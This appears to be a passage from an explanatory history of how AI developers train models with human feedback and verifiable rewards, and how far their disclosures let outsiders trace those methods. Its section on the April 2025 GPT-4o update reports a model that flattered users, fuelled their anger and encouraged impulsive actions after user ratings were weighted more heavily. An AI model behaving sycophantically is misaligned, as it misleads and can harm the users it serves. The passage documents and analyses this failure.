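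The formula for the best policy applies here too. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate above 99%. Real training falls short of this, but the calculation shows why checkable rewards can be effective when the starting model succeeds occasionally. The result depends heavily on the starting model, because training has no correct answer to reinforce if the model never produces one.

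The central idea, learning from a known score, is ordinary reinforcement learning and did not come from research on human feedback. Christiano and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2017. The closest ancestor in this history may be Sequence Tutor, the 2016 work on melodies, which combined rewards from written rules with a KL penalty.

Many of the methods and much of the code did come through RLHF. The Tülu 3 paper presents the model's last training stage as a change to the RLHF objective, and ByteDance's verl library, which supports this kind of training, contains code adapted from an RLHF library. A model's skill at competition mathematics may therefore owe something to OpenAI's 2019 engineering, but it owes little to the discovery that people's comparisons can train a reward model.

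Developers also combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes rule-based rewards for mathematics and code and, for more general requests, reward models that represent human preferences. Training on checkable answers is therefore weak evidence that a company has stopped using human judgements.

### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI accidentally provided some of the best evidence that human feedback still shaped ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o, one of the product's models, in April 2025. The update, fully released on 25 April, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

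In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to teach its models. It admitted that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company says it fine-tunes a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

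An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 higher on the user signal. The flattering answer's total is 0.28 lower if the primary signal has 90% of the weight, but 0.08 higher if that weight drops to 60%. If the two answers started out equally likely and β = 0.1, this change in weight would move the ratio of flattering to frank answers from about 1:16 to about 2:1.

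These statements are strong evidence. OpenAI identified the product, the update, the human data and the stage of training that used it, whereas its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT was vague about the algorithm behind the product. It wrote within days of the events and had little to gain by inventing the story, since it was admitting that its own use of customers' ratings had probably made the product worse. But both posts come from one company, so they count as little more than one statement.

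They also suggest RLHF in the narrow sense. During reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the model writes new responses and the company rates them according to the reward signals. Users haven't seen these responses or given them a thumbs-up, so OpenAI would need to predict from old ratings how users would react to them. A model that does this is a reward model. OpenAI didn't explicitly say it used one this way, but it is hard to see how else the signal could have worked.

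The episode can't show how much human feedback contributed in total. OpenAI didn't identify the primary signal, which might have come from paid labelers' comparisons, from an AI model applying written rules, or from both. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the flattery can't be attributed entirely to the ratings.

The episode confirmed the 2020 warning from Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence about learning directly from users. OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the flattery, partly because they relied on opinions similar to the users' feedback. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

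### What the newest documents disclose

By late 2026, the leading companies' statements about new models were less useful for tracing training methods. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which accompanies the model and reports safety tests, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". This confirms that OpenAI used reinforcement learning and graded the model's outputs, but the grader could be a person, a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers. ChatGPT's launch post four years earlier had named human rankings, a reward model and PPO.

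European law also requires a public summary of the training data. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model went on the EU market on 3 September 2026 and that its training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Readers cannot tell from such a size range whether people compared answers, because the comparisons would be too small a share of the total. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which at an assumed 1,000 tokens each would equal about 0.014% of 10 trillion tokens.

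Anthropic's documents contain stronger hints. In its May 2025 card for Claude 4, the company listed human feedback among its training techniques and explained that hired workers helped by choosing between answers. Its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers, so people probably still supply judgements. But crowd workers also test models and try to provoke bad behaviour, so the section doesn't establish that their choices trained a reward model.

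Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The private datasets could include human comparisons, and the synthetic data could include AI judgements of the kind used in Constitutional AI, so the description is consistent with almost any combination of training methods.

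It also seems to have become routine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews these cards at length and concentrates on what is new in each. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the section on training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". The cards exist mainly to report tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, opens with the models' capabilities and the risks of biological weapons, automated AI research and cyberattacks.

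Google's clearest statement in this history is still its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, which listed RLHF with a reward model. That report can't establish how Google trained Gemini 4, which came three years and several generations later.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights don't record who judged its answers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Without it, an outsider can't check whether the preference data came from people, another model or both. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code as well as its weights.

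None of the 2026 phrases quoted here establishes that a current model learned from human preferences or suggests that companies have stopped using such preferences. Before April 2025, OpenAI's routine documents gave little idea of how much users' ratings mattered to ChatGPT. The company explained this only after an update had gone wrong in public.

### Is tracing getting easier or harder?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

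The companies' behaviour changed less than the fall suggests. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score.

Two of the questions are directly relevant to tracing a training method: whether a company discloses all its training stages, and whether it explains the objective of each. These questions stayed largely the same between editions, so they allow a fairer comparison than the total does. Wan and colleagues found that roughly half the companies disclosed this information in 2025, fewer than before. But the group of companies also changed, which could account for part of the decline.

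Twelve other questions cover how companies acquire data, including where new human-written data comes from and what instructions the workers receive. OpenAI satisfied one, Anthropic three and Google four. IBM satisfied all twelve, so companies that don't disclose this information are choosing not to. The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data and that competition discourages them from discussing computing power. Copyright lawsuits don't explain why a company wouldn't say whether people ranked its model's answers, though competition might.

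Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary of the results, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. This comparison doesn't depend on the wording of the questions. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024, but the researchers had to assemble the company's 2025 report themselves.

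The index covers models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it can't show whether disclosure improved in 2026. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". If companies share training records with regulators in private, officials may be able to establish how a current model learned from people when historians can't.
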